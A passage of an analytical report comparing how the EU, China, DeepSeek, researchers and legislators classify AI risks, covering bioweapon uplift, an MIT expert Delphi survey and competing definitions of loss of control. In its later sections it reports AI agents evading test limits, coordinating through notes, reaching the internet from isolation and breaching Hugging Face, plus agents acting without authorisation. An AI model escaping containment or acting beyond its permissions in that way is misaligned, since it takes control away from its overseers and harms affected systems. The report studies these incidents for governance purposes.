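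Chinese researchers do not all use this scheme. In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, 贾, 张 and colleagues (2026) call existing ways of classifying and grading language-model risks fragmented. They propose two families of risk instead of three, and ratings of high, medium and low instead of five grades.

The developer DeepSeek has yet another system. Its policy, which IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* summarised on 3 December 2026, borrows the term "systemic risk" but rates a model by comparing it with its rivals:

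- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek may release it and its parameters.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but is behind the global frontier. DeepSeek must first check it against safety red lines and reduce the risks.
- **L3:** The model is at or beyond the global frontier. DeepSeek may not release the parameters unless it can show a sufficient margin of safety.

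Comparing a model with those already available is a sensible way to measure the risk one release adds, since a criminal gains little from a model weaker than one they can already get. The EU's Code similarly exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is free to download. But the comparison is a poor measure of total risk. If another company releases a stronger open model, DeepSeek's L2 model drops to L1 with no change in what it can do, even though the total risk has probably risen.

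### AI help with a biological weapon

Both systems cover the risk of someone using AI to make a biological weapon, so this risk is a good test of how far one system can be translated into the other.

The European Union's risk tiers for uses of AI do little to address terrorist misuse, because they apply to products put on the market. The EU instead treats this hazard as a systemic risk, in the category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The model's developer measures what the model can do, for example by giving it exam questions, asking experts to try to get dangerous answers out of it, or comparing novices who have its help with novices who do not. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, compares the result with its own criteria and reports to the AI Office.

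Version 2.0 of China's framework listed the loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. People's Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* quotes the explanation that training data may include basic knowledge about such weapons, that some systems can also look up documents, and that extremists could use both to design and make a weapon. Version 3.0 classifies malicious use as an application risk and the weak safeguards that let a model answer questions about these weapons as an inherent risk, so this hazard also falls into more than one family.

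| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Systemic risk | Application risk |
| What it covers | The most capable general-purpose models | AI in general |
| Basis of the rating | Tests of capability, with an estimate of probability and severity | Scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use |
| Who rates it | The developer, by its own criteria, with a report to the AI Office | Companies, following national guidance and industry rules, with regulators able to check |
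| Result | A tier that the company defines | One of five grades |

Both texts describe much the same hazard, in which a model gives someone who wants to do harm the knowledge they lack. Raw test results can also be used under both frameworks if the tester describes the task and the participants. For example, a Chinese laboratory could repeat the 200-novice experiment and compare the results.

One company's "Critical" rating has no equivalent among the five Chinese grades, because the company measured how much its model helps novices, while the Chinese grade also reflects how many people use the system and what for. Matching the Chinese and EU lists by the phrase "loss of control" would also pair two different risks. The Chinese entry uses the phrase for weapons knowledge that gets into the wrong hands, while the EU's Code uses it for a separate risk, that people can no longer control the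 model itself.

Both systems have a gap for specialised AI tools. Suppose a university builds an AI system that only designs proteins for viruses and has 300 users. It could help a skilled attacker more than a chatbot with 300 million users could. But it has no systemic risk in the EU's sense because it is not a general-purpose model, and if the university built it only for scientific research, the AI Act does not apply at all. The Chinese framework does cover it, but the tool would score low on scale of use because it has so few users.

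Neither rating is enough for a national register, because the likelihood of an attack also depends on how many people try. If three groups a year attempted a biological attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 0.6% over the two years that British officials use for malicious risks. If AI multiplied each group's chance by 2.5, as it did for the novices, the total would rise to about 1.5%, and the British likelihood score would rise from 2 to 3. If only one group tried every ten years, the chance would rise from 0.02% to 0.05%, and the score would stay at 1. Real attackers also need materials and practical skill, so a paper exercise may exaggerate the effect. The developer can measure the multiplier, but only an intelligence agency has much idea of how many groups are trying.

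### What researchers have found about comparing frameworks

The bioweapon example fits a wider pattern, in which officials and companies agree more about what could go wrong than about how to describe or measure it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reviewed company policies and official documents, including American guidance, a draft of the EU Code and the international safety report that the UK commissioned. Weapons, cyber attacks and models that act without human oversight came up repeatedly, but the review found no common definition of an intolerable risk and no common scale. Terms also differ. For example, the paper uses "model autonomy" for roughly what the Code calls loss of control.

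A common scale would be hard to agree on. In principle, a threshold should be a level of risk, but estimates for rare catastrophes vary so widely that they may not show clearly whether a threshold has been crossed. Companies therefore use capability as a substitute, which they can test but which is an imperfect guide to risk.

Another approach is to leave the frameworks as they are and link their entries. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) argue that regulators and companies need a clear way to map risks from one framework to another. Their team included contributors from Chinese technology companies and European research groups. They point out that the AI Act classifies risks by how a system is used and China's framework by the source of the risk, while the MIT AI Risk Repository bases its categories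 on a catalogue of published research.

They prefer to sort risks by impact and propose five areas, from misuse and crime to catastrophic and existential risks. This is difficult even in their own scheme, which puts access to dangerous knowledge under misuse but lower barriers to dangerous capabilities under catastrophic risks, so AI help with a biological weapon could fall under either. They accept that one incident often belongs to several areas and suggest classifying it by its main impact. For a failed attack, that would mean choosing between its actual and potential impact.

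Two categories can also share a name but cover different risks. The International AI Safety Report, which Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe, separates malicious use from systemic risks. A biological attack counts as malicious use in that report but as a systemic risk in the EU, so anyone who matched the two "systemic" categories would leave it out of the comparison.

Even identical risk categories would not show what governments require. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines individual provisions on risk assessment, model testing, prohibitions and incident reporting in places that have no leading AI developer, including the EU. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had rules or guidance in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction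 legally required a model developer to test its models. The study is a working paper and leaves out the United States and China, so its findings mainly concern countries that receive these models rather than those that build them.

Schwab and colleagues also cite a comparison of the EU's incident rules with California's. The Californian law covers "critical safety incidents" and "catastrophic risk", and neither term has a direct counterpart in the EU. The same event could therefore be reportable under one law but not the other, and a combined total of reports would be meaningless. Neither law requires near misses to be reported.

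### Why a regulator and an emergency planner need different lists

The differences are inconvenient, but some have good reasons. A company has to know which rules apply before it launches a product. If the legal tier depended on the estimated probability of harm, the company's duties could change whenever an expert revised the estimate, and any dispute over a rule would require arguing about a forecast. A list of uses is crude, but a lawyer can use it to work out which tier a product falls into.

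An emergency planner, by contrast, needs to know how many people have no water and for how long, not whether the failed system was legally high-risk or minimal-risk. A legal category such as "critical infrastructure" is as hard to rate as the American categories, so the planner needs a specific event and a list of what the response would require.

A developer who wants to stop a model from helping with weapons needs to know whether the fault lies in the training data, the safeguards or the documents the model can look up. China's risk families help with this because they group risks by the source of the harm, but they are less useful for deciding whether to buy more vaccines.

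Forcing everyone to use one taxonomy would be a mistake. Separate lists do less damage if their maintainers record the same basic facts about an event: what the system did, who was running it, what harm followed and what harm might have followed. A regulator and a planner can then classify the same case in their own ways. If they exchange only labels, each has to guess the facts behind the other's label.

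### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which build the most advanced AI models, use different terms for AI risk. This is now a practical problem for talks between them. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported.

China's classification of AI risk comes partly from the TC260 framework. President Xi Jinping told a conference in July that the authorities should watch both intrinsic and derivative risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that the day after version 3.0 of the framework came out, the foreign ministry's spokesperson cited it when asked about American warnings. The US Congress has concentrated on how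 powerful the models are, with proposals for audits, emergency shutdown switches and a ban on superintelligence, according to OhmyNews.

Observers disagree about how much this matters. OhmyNews argues that China and the United States define the threat differently. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. Tse is probably right about the worst hazards, since both sides worry about weapons and escaped models. OhmyNews is more convincing about less central issues. If China's negotiators raise export controls as an AI safety risk, the Americans will see a trade dispute, and the two sides could spend months on the agenda.

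The incident channel needs less agreement than the dialogue, but it still needs a threshold for what counts as an incident. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a test at the UK's AI Security Institute. TC260 would recognise this as a model breaking rules to complete a task. A test that harmed nobody would not meet the EU's definition of a serious incident, which covers only events that lead to death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

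The threshold would determine how often the two governments use the channel. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute recorded 19 cases, across ten test runs, of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. If every such case required a message to the other government, officials would soon stop reading the messages. A threshold that counted only deaths would have triggered no message when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

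The United States and China could avoid much of the argument over whether a risk is inherent, systemic or catastrophic by agreeing on specific events to report. For instance, each could promise to call the other if an AI system run from its territory has entered a computer in the other country without permission, or if the operators cannot stop a system that has access to outside networks. The caller would say which system it is, what it has reached and whether it is still running.

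China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese power company, a quick call to explain that nobody had ordered it might prevent retaliation. But a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call, so China would want to see the agent's instructions and a record of its actions before trusting the explanation.

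## A common list of AI risks and what 272 experts made of it

Governments that categorize AI risks differently could compare their findings if they matched their categories to a shared list. Researchers at MIT and several other institutions have built such a list, the AI Risk Repository, from many existing ones. Some of these researchers then asked 272 experts how likely each kind of risk was to end in catastrophe. The answers are the most detailed set of AI risk probabilities so far, but they are easy to misread.

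### 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) aimed to reduce confusion over the names of AI risks. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data, or to a government using AI to watch its citizens. People also use different names for the same risk.

In April 2024 the researchers searched a database of academic papers and seven collections of preprints. They added papers cited by the ones they found and suggestions from experts, for a total of 17,288 documents. They screened 7,945 titles and abstracts, using software that learned from their choices, and stopped when the rest looked unlikely to be useful. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified, so the March 2026 version draws on 74 documents.

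The researchers kept only broad, English-language classifications of AI risk. They left out frameworks for a single sector, so a hospital would also need a more specialised list.

They copied out every category and subcategory in the 74 documents, which gave 1,725 entries. The number of distinct risks is much smaller, because a framework that lists "privacy risks" with "leaking sensitive information" underneath adds two entries, and other frameworks that mention privacy add more.

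The researchers sorted the entries in two ways, each time taking an existing classification and revising it until it fit the entries. The first sorts risks by cause: whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it came before or after deployment. The second sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
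| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
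| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

About 86% of the entries had enough detail to sort by cause. In the frameworks, 42% of those risks come from AI systems and 38% from human decisions, while 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it. These figures describe what people have written about, so they are not a sound basis for estimating where harm comes from.

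The average framework covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 20. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, appeared in 7% of frameworks. These gaps are a good reason to use the repository as a checklist. An official who had compared the AI entry in Britain's Chronic Risks Analysis with the 24 subdomains would have noticed that the entry left out AI systems that pursue their own goals.

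### Sorting one power cut

The earlier example of an AI agent that causes a long power cut while pursuing a carelessly set target shows how the sorting works.

1. The agent cut the power, so the cause is an AI system. Someone who put more weight on the designers' mistake could choose "other", which includes interactions between people and AI.
2. An outcome is intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal. The designers did not expect a power cut, so it is unintentional. But the agent may have worked out that cutting the power would help it reach its target, and the short definition does not specify whose expectations count.
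3. The power cut happened after deployment, although the mistake came earlier.
4. The domain is AI system safety, failures and limitations. The best subdomain is AI pursuing its own goals, which includes conflicts that people introduce by accident during design.

Other power cuts would end up elsewhere.

| What causes the power cut | Cause | Intended? | Subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent pursues a careless target | AI | No | AI pursuing its own goals |
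| Criminals use AI to write malware | Human | Yes | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| A control system fails in an unusual storm | AI | No | Lack of robustness |

Slattery and colleagues describe the domains as a way to sort risks by their effects, but several subdomains are causes. Competitive dynamics, for example, covers races that lead companies or countries to release unsafe systems. The harm those systems do would usually also belong in another subdomain. The researchers accept that the domains overlap, and have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way they did.

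### What government documents cover

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the project behind the repository, has used the 24 subdomains to compare about 1,000 laws, standards and policy documents. A language model rated how well each document covered each subdomain. The most widely covered subdomains were attacks on AI systems, governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, devaluation of human effort, concentration of power and environmental harm.

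One likely reason is that regulators already had laws and technical standards for security and privacy. The collection also includes only documents that deal directly with AI. A competition law or a limit on power station emissions can restrain an AI company without mentioning AI, so low coverage does not prove that a risk is unregulated. Most of the documents are American, and many are proposals that never became law.

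The result for governance failure is unreliable. The initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the language model did not interpret the category well enough for the finding to be used. The model tends to mark the risk as covered whenever a document uses governance terms, as most documents about AI regulation do.

Even a fairly accurate model can give a misleading count for a rare subject. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents cover multi-agent risks. A model that finds all 50 but wrongly adds 10% of the other 950 would count 145, and about two thirds of those would be mistakes. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from the Georgetown University centre that maintains the collection, describes a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The initiative's page on *AI Governance* describes a full validation study as still under way. Until that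 study is finished, the map is useful for finding relevant documents but unreliable for counting them.

### How the experts gave their answers

The repository does not include estimates of how likely or severe each risk is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate both using a Delphi study. Experts in a Delphi study answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and repeating the questions lets people correct misunderstandings.

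The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries. Each needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through professional networks or nominated themselves through an open form. Among those who named a type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and 9 at frontier AI companies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

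The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Someone might give 10 points to "negligible", 20 to "minor", 40 to "substantial", 20 to "severe" and 10 to "catastrophic". The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

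| Level | Deaths or injuries | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
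| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue as they are, with no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

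The experts considered users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors.

### The estimates and how far they differ

Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five with the highest average severity.

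| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
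| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Five risks stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations: the three at 11% or 12% in the table, environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. Concentration of power and environmental harm are also among the subjects the government documents covered least. But the estimate for environmental harm comes from at most 34 people, who had all chosen it as one of their subjects.

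The order of the top five risks means very little, because their severity scores differ by 0.05 on a five-point scale and most of the intervals overlap. The study supports the claim that the experts worry more about weapons than about some other risks, but not a ranking of weapons against dangerous capabilities.

Individual experts disagreed much more than the intervals suggest, because the intervals measure only the uncertainty in the average. If half the panel said 2% and the other half said 41%, the average would be 21.5%, even though nobody believed that figure. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was, especially for risks with no historical record.

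Their written comments show the same split. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40%, while the panel's average was at most 17%. On the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, one expert thought no released system could yet form any. Another expected that by 2030 models would be able to carry out sustained attacks on infrastructure without help, and thought catastrophe quite likely if nothing changed.

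The list changed somewhat when the researchers asked everyone, whatever their field, to pick up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by concentration of power at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came 8th on this list but 20th for severity. The specialists may know something the others don't, or people may worry about harms that the scale measures badly.

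### A million deaths or $100 billion

A risk counts as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does some other harm on the scale of civilisation. Meeting any one of these criteria is enough.

These thresholds are far apart. At $10 million a life, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. The financial threshold of $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, which would count only as "severe" on the same scale. The British scale is more consistent. Its top level starts at about 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds, and at £10 million a life, 1,000 deaths come to £10 billion.

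The problem remains even without putting a price on a life, which some people will object to. Suppose one expert sees a 20% chance that AI-assisted crime will cost $100 billion and almost no chance of a million deaths. Another sees a 20% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills millions. Both give "catastrophic" 20 points, but a government would want to respond very differently to the two risks.

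TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* calls the threshold "deliberately high", which is fair for deaths but doubtful for money. A worldwide loss of $100 billion over five years averages $20 billion a year, or less than 0.02% of the world economy. Several experts read the scale this way. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, and another thought the same of scams. A third pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost one year's pay, the total would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was good for most people.

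The researchers had already seen part of this problem in a trial of the survey, where the financial threshold was $10 billion. They raised it because some damage had passed that level, but the change left a gap in the scale. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no correct level to choose, and one expert asked what to do.

An expert who believes that losses have already reached the threshold should logically answer close to 100%. If a fifth of a panel did so and everyone else answered 1%, the average would be about 21%. That is similar to the real figure for weapons and cyberattacks, but it would mostly reflect a disagreement about how to read the scale. The published averages do not show how many experts answered this way.

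The answers also depend on how each expert defined an AI-enabled attack. The expert who thought the threshold had already been passed counted all the damage from cyberattacks that involved AI, not only the damage AI added.

These problems limit what a national register can use from the study. The likelihoods cover a stated period but not a defined event, and they apply to the whole world. Britain has roughly 3% of the world economy. If it bore that share of a $100 billion loss, it would lose $3 billion, which is one level below catastrophic on the British scale.

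Saeri and colleagues argue that many official frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT research group behind the study, made the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The comparison is convincing when the catastrophe is a million deaths. But the frameworks the researchers cite are American dam safety guidelines, and a dam failure is a single accident that kills people downstream. A 10% chance that AI-related fraud adds up to $100 billion worldwide is serious, but it is a different kind of problem.

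### Why the percentages cannot be added

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are related, so 18 risks at 10% or more do not necessarily make one almost certain. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If all 18 described the same event, it would be 10%.

The real risks are somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a company racing its rivals releases a model too early, and terrorists use it to make a biological weapon. The attack could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and perhaps governance failure. Saeri and colleagues separate dangerous capabilities from weapons and cyberattacks by asking whether the harm requires a person to use AI as a weapon, but they accept that help with a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Yet in a supplement they describe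 the categories as designed to be mutually exclusive.

The average estimates for the five risks in the table add up to 89.9%. That would be the chance of at least one catastrophe only if no two could happen together. The chance would be 63% if the risks were independent, and 21.5% if the smaller ones happened only when the largest did. The researchers did not ask about overlaps, so the study gives no basis for choosing among these figures, and they warn against combining the percentages at all.

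### What the press reported

The experts' figure of about one in five covers large financial losses and other harms as well as deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened by presenting it as a one-in-five chance of AI "causing mass harm that could kill millions" within five years. The experts did not estimate the chance of millions of deaths alone, which could be much lower. Axios gave the full definition further down, but many readers would have seen only the first sentence.

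The article also wrongly suggested that all five risks on its list stayed above 10% after mitigation. Competitive dynamics fell to 7%, and false information fell below 10%. In the study, only three risks are among both the five most severe and the five that stay above 10% with mitigation.

International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) made a different mistake by stating in its headline that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The 21.5% figure is the average probability that the experts gave, so it does not show how many of them held any particular view. By coincidence, 21.6% of the experts chose dangerous capabilities as a top concern, but the others may also have thought such capabilities possible.

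NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* got the main point right in one sentence with "mass casualties or losses exceeding $100 billion". The full definition is slightly longer than "could kill millions", and a government that publishes a score for AI should expect some newspapers to omit part of the definition.

### Experts and forecasters

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the panel's weaknesses. Its members study AI risk, but they have no record of accurate forecasts. People who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and specialists may be most worried about their own subject. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The researchers also did not ask which measures would work, so a government could not use the study to choose between them.

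Earlier research on long-range forecasts found that experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records. Saeri and colleagues cite tournaments in which estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Those tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, so lower estimates were to be expected. The researchers describe their own results as broadly consistent with forecasting websites to within a factor of ten. This is a loose test, since 20% and 2% would count as consistent.

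Experts may also have found it hard to express small probabilities. Experts with 100 points to divide tend to use round numbers, and one wondered whether a habit of moving in steps of five or ten was affecting the results. The average was above 5% for all 24 risks, even with mitigation, including AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer. One expert put the chance that this risk is nothing at more than 99.999%. The scale had no column for harm to AI systems, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions from the AI welfare rating.

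The Delphi results give some support to RAND's researchers, who doubted that even a structured survey could produce reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe. The most quoted numbers depend heavily on how people read one row of a table.

The reason to ask experts anyway is that officials have to make decisions before there is a record. Even where American agencies gave no likelihoods for their sectors, someone still had to judge the risk to decide how much to spend. A structured survey at least records what the experts assumed and where they disagreed. If a minister relies on one trusted adviser, nobody can check whether that adviser is unusually pessimistic.

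Comparisons between the two scenarios are also more trustworthy than the percentages, because the same experts used the same scale for both, and anyone who read "catastrophic" too broadly probably did so both times. With pragmatic mitigations, the average chance of catastrophe fell by more than half for competitive dynamics but by only about two fifths for concentration of power. The experts explained that the companies that develop AI are often best placed to gain from it, and safeguards on a model do not change that. The difference between the two risks is useful to a government even if every percentage is too high, though some of it may come from experts imagining different policies.

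The experts' written reasons may be the most useful part for anyone building a risk register. They describe specific ways harm could happen, such as an agent deleting a passenger database while completing a routine task, and an assessor can turn these into scenarios with a defined loss. A later panel could then estimate deaths and costs separately. It would also have new evidence, because the experts gave their last answers in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

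## Loss of control: one term, several sizes of risk

The experts in the MIT survey understood "catastrophic" in different ways, which made their percentages hard to interpret. The meaning of "loss of control" varies even more. It has already happened several times and done modest harm under some definitions, while under others it has never happened and might be the worst disaster in history. An official who writes the phrase in a risk register, as British officials have in their unpublished one, has to choose a definition before estimating likelihood or impact.

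### The definitions side by side

Older industries also use "loss of control" for events of very different sizes. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, and in car safety it can mean a skid, according to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. In the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction like the one at Chernobyl. With AI, people mostly disagree about how hard it must be to regain control, and how much harm must follow, for an event to count as loss of control.

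The International AI Safety Report has used two definitions of loss of control. In the 2025 edition, AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This change can affect which cases count. Suppose an AI system has copied itself into hundreds of data centres, and engineers know they can remove it by shutting them all down for a month. The case arguably falls outside the 2025 definition because the engineers have a clear path to regaining control, but it falls within the 2026 one because the shutdown would be ruinously expensive.

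The 2025 edition also described an active form, in which AI systems undermine human control, and a passive form, in which people gradually give control away by relying on AI for so many decisions. The 2026 chapter on loss of control covers only the active form. In British terms, the passive form would be a chronic risk and the active form could be an acute one, so officials need to know which form they mean before they can choose the right list.

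The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of loss of control on failed oversight. It finds no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and urges governments to work with developers on a clear, shared definition and criteria for detecting incidents.

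Legislators have added their own definitions. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader.

| Source | What goes wrong | Can people regain control? | Harm required |
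|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | A system disobeys instructions, exceeds its intended scope or evades shutdown, among other things | Not specified | None for most forms |
| EU Code of Practice | People lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Not specified | Enough to be a systemic risk |
| RAND, 2025 | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI | Not specified | Potentially catastrophic |
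| SB 53, reportable incident | Loss of control of a frontier model | Not specified | Death or bodily injury |
| International report, 2025 | AI operates outside anyone's control | No clear path | Not specified |
| International report, 2026 | AI operates outside anyone's control | Only at extreme cost, or never | Not specified |

California's definition covers some cases that both international definitions exclude, and leaves out others that they include. Suppose a frontier model runs a warehouse robot, ignores a command to stop and breaks a worker's arm before someone shuts it down. The model's developer would have to report the incident in California, but it would fall far short of either international definition. An AI system that nobody could remove from the world's computers would meet both international definitions, but it would not meet California's until it injured someone.

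### How Apollo sized its scenarios

Stix and colleagues looked for a way through by studying what researchers describe when they write about loss of control. They sort events into three degrees:

- **Deviation:** The event causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control:** The event causes great damage. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
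- **Strict loss of control:** The harm is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

They do not regard deviation as loss of control at all.

To find the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. They kept scenarios that fitted any of four definitions, including those of the EU Code and the 2025 international report, leaving 40. They then dropped every scenario too vague for them to estimate its economic impact, which left 12. Four ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in failures of critical infrastructure. The others were a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

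For half of the 12, they used an existing cost estimate for the same or a very similar disaster. For example, a published estimate for a long blackout can also be used for an equally long blackout caused by AI. For the other half, they made their own rough calculations.

They plotted the results on a chart with severity (how many people the event affects and how badly) on one axis and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm) on the other. They used economic impact to measure both, reasoning that more severe disasters and longer ones both cost more. The scenarios seldom gave enough detail to estimate the cost of persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure on both axes.

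All 12 points therefore lie on one diagonal line, so the chart cannot show an event that costs little but that nobody can stop, or one that costs a great deal but that engineers stop within an hour. This is a serious weakness because the international definitions depend on whether people can regain control, and the chart does not measure that independently.

The axes run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

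score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A loss of $1 scores 0, one of about $23 million scores 50, and one of $550 trillion scores 100. The least costly of the 12 scenarios cost $30 billion, which scores 71.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion of damage, a score of 62. Stix and colleagues adjusted this figure for inflation from a 2011 US assessment, in which the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies treated a cyber attack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. But for floods, earthquakes and cyber attacks on physical infrastructure, the agencies used a threshold of only $100 million, or about $140 million after the same adjustment. If an AI agent did $500 million of damage to a power network, the incident would be a national-level event under the lower threshold but a deviation under the $1.4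 billion one.

The 12 scenarios offer little support for any particular threshold. Even the least costly exceeds the current one by a factor of more than 20, so a threshold of $5 billion or $25 billion would fit them just as well. People who write about AI disasters also tend to choose dramatic ones, and extinction is unusually easy to put a dollar figure on, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. The lack of small events in this literature is good evidence of what researchers worry about, but weaker evidence of how a law or register should define the term.

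The extinction scenarios are near the top of the scale, whose maximum of $550 trillion is less than $70,000 for each person alive. At $10 million per life, the deaths alone would cost about 150 times that maximum. Stix and colleagues call the maximum illustrative, and it is unsuitable for cost-benefit calculations. Their taxonomy also gives no likelihoods, so it supplies at most one of the two quantities an assessor needs to estimate the size of a risk.

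### Fifty-four days in 2026

The Hugging Face breach is the best real case for testing the definitions. OpenAI gives its own account of the breach in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In May 2026, OpenAI was training research models it did not intend to release. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. On 12 May, one left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages. On 26 May, an agent found a way to reach the internet through the same store. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

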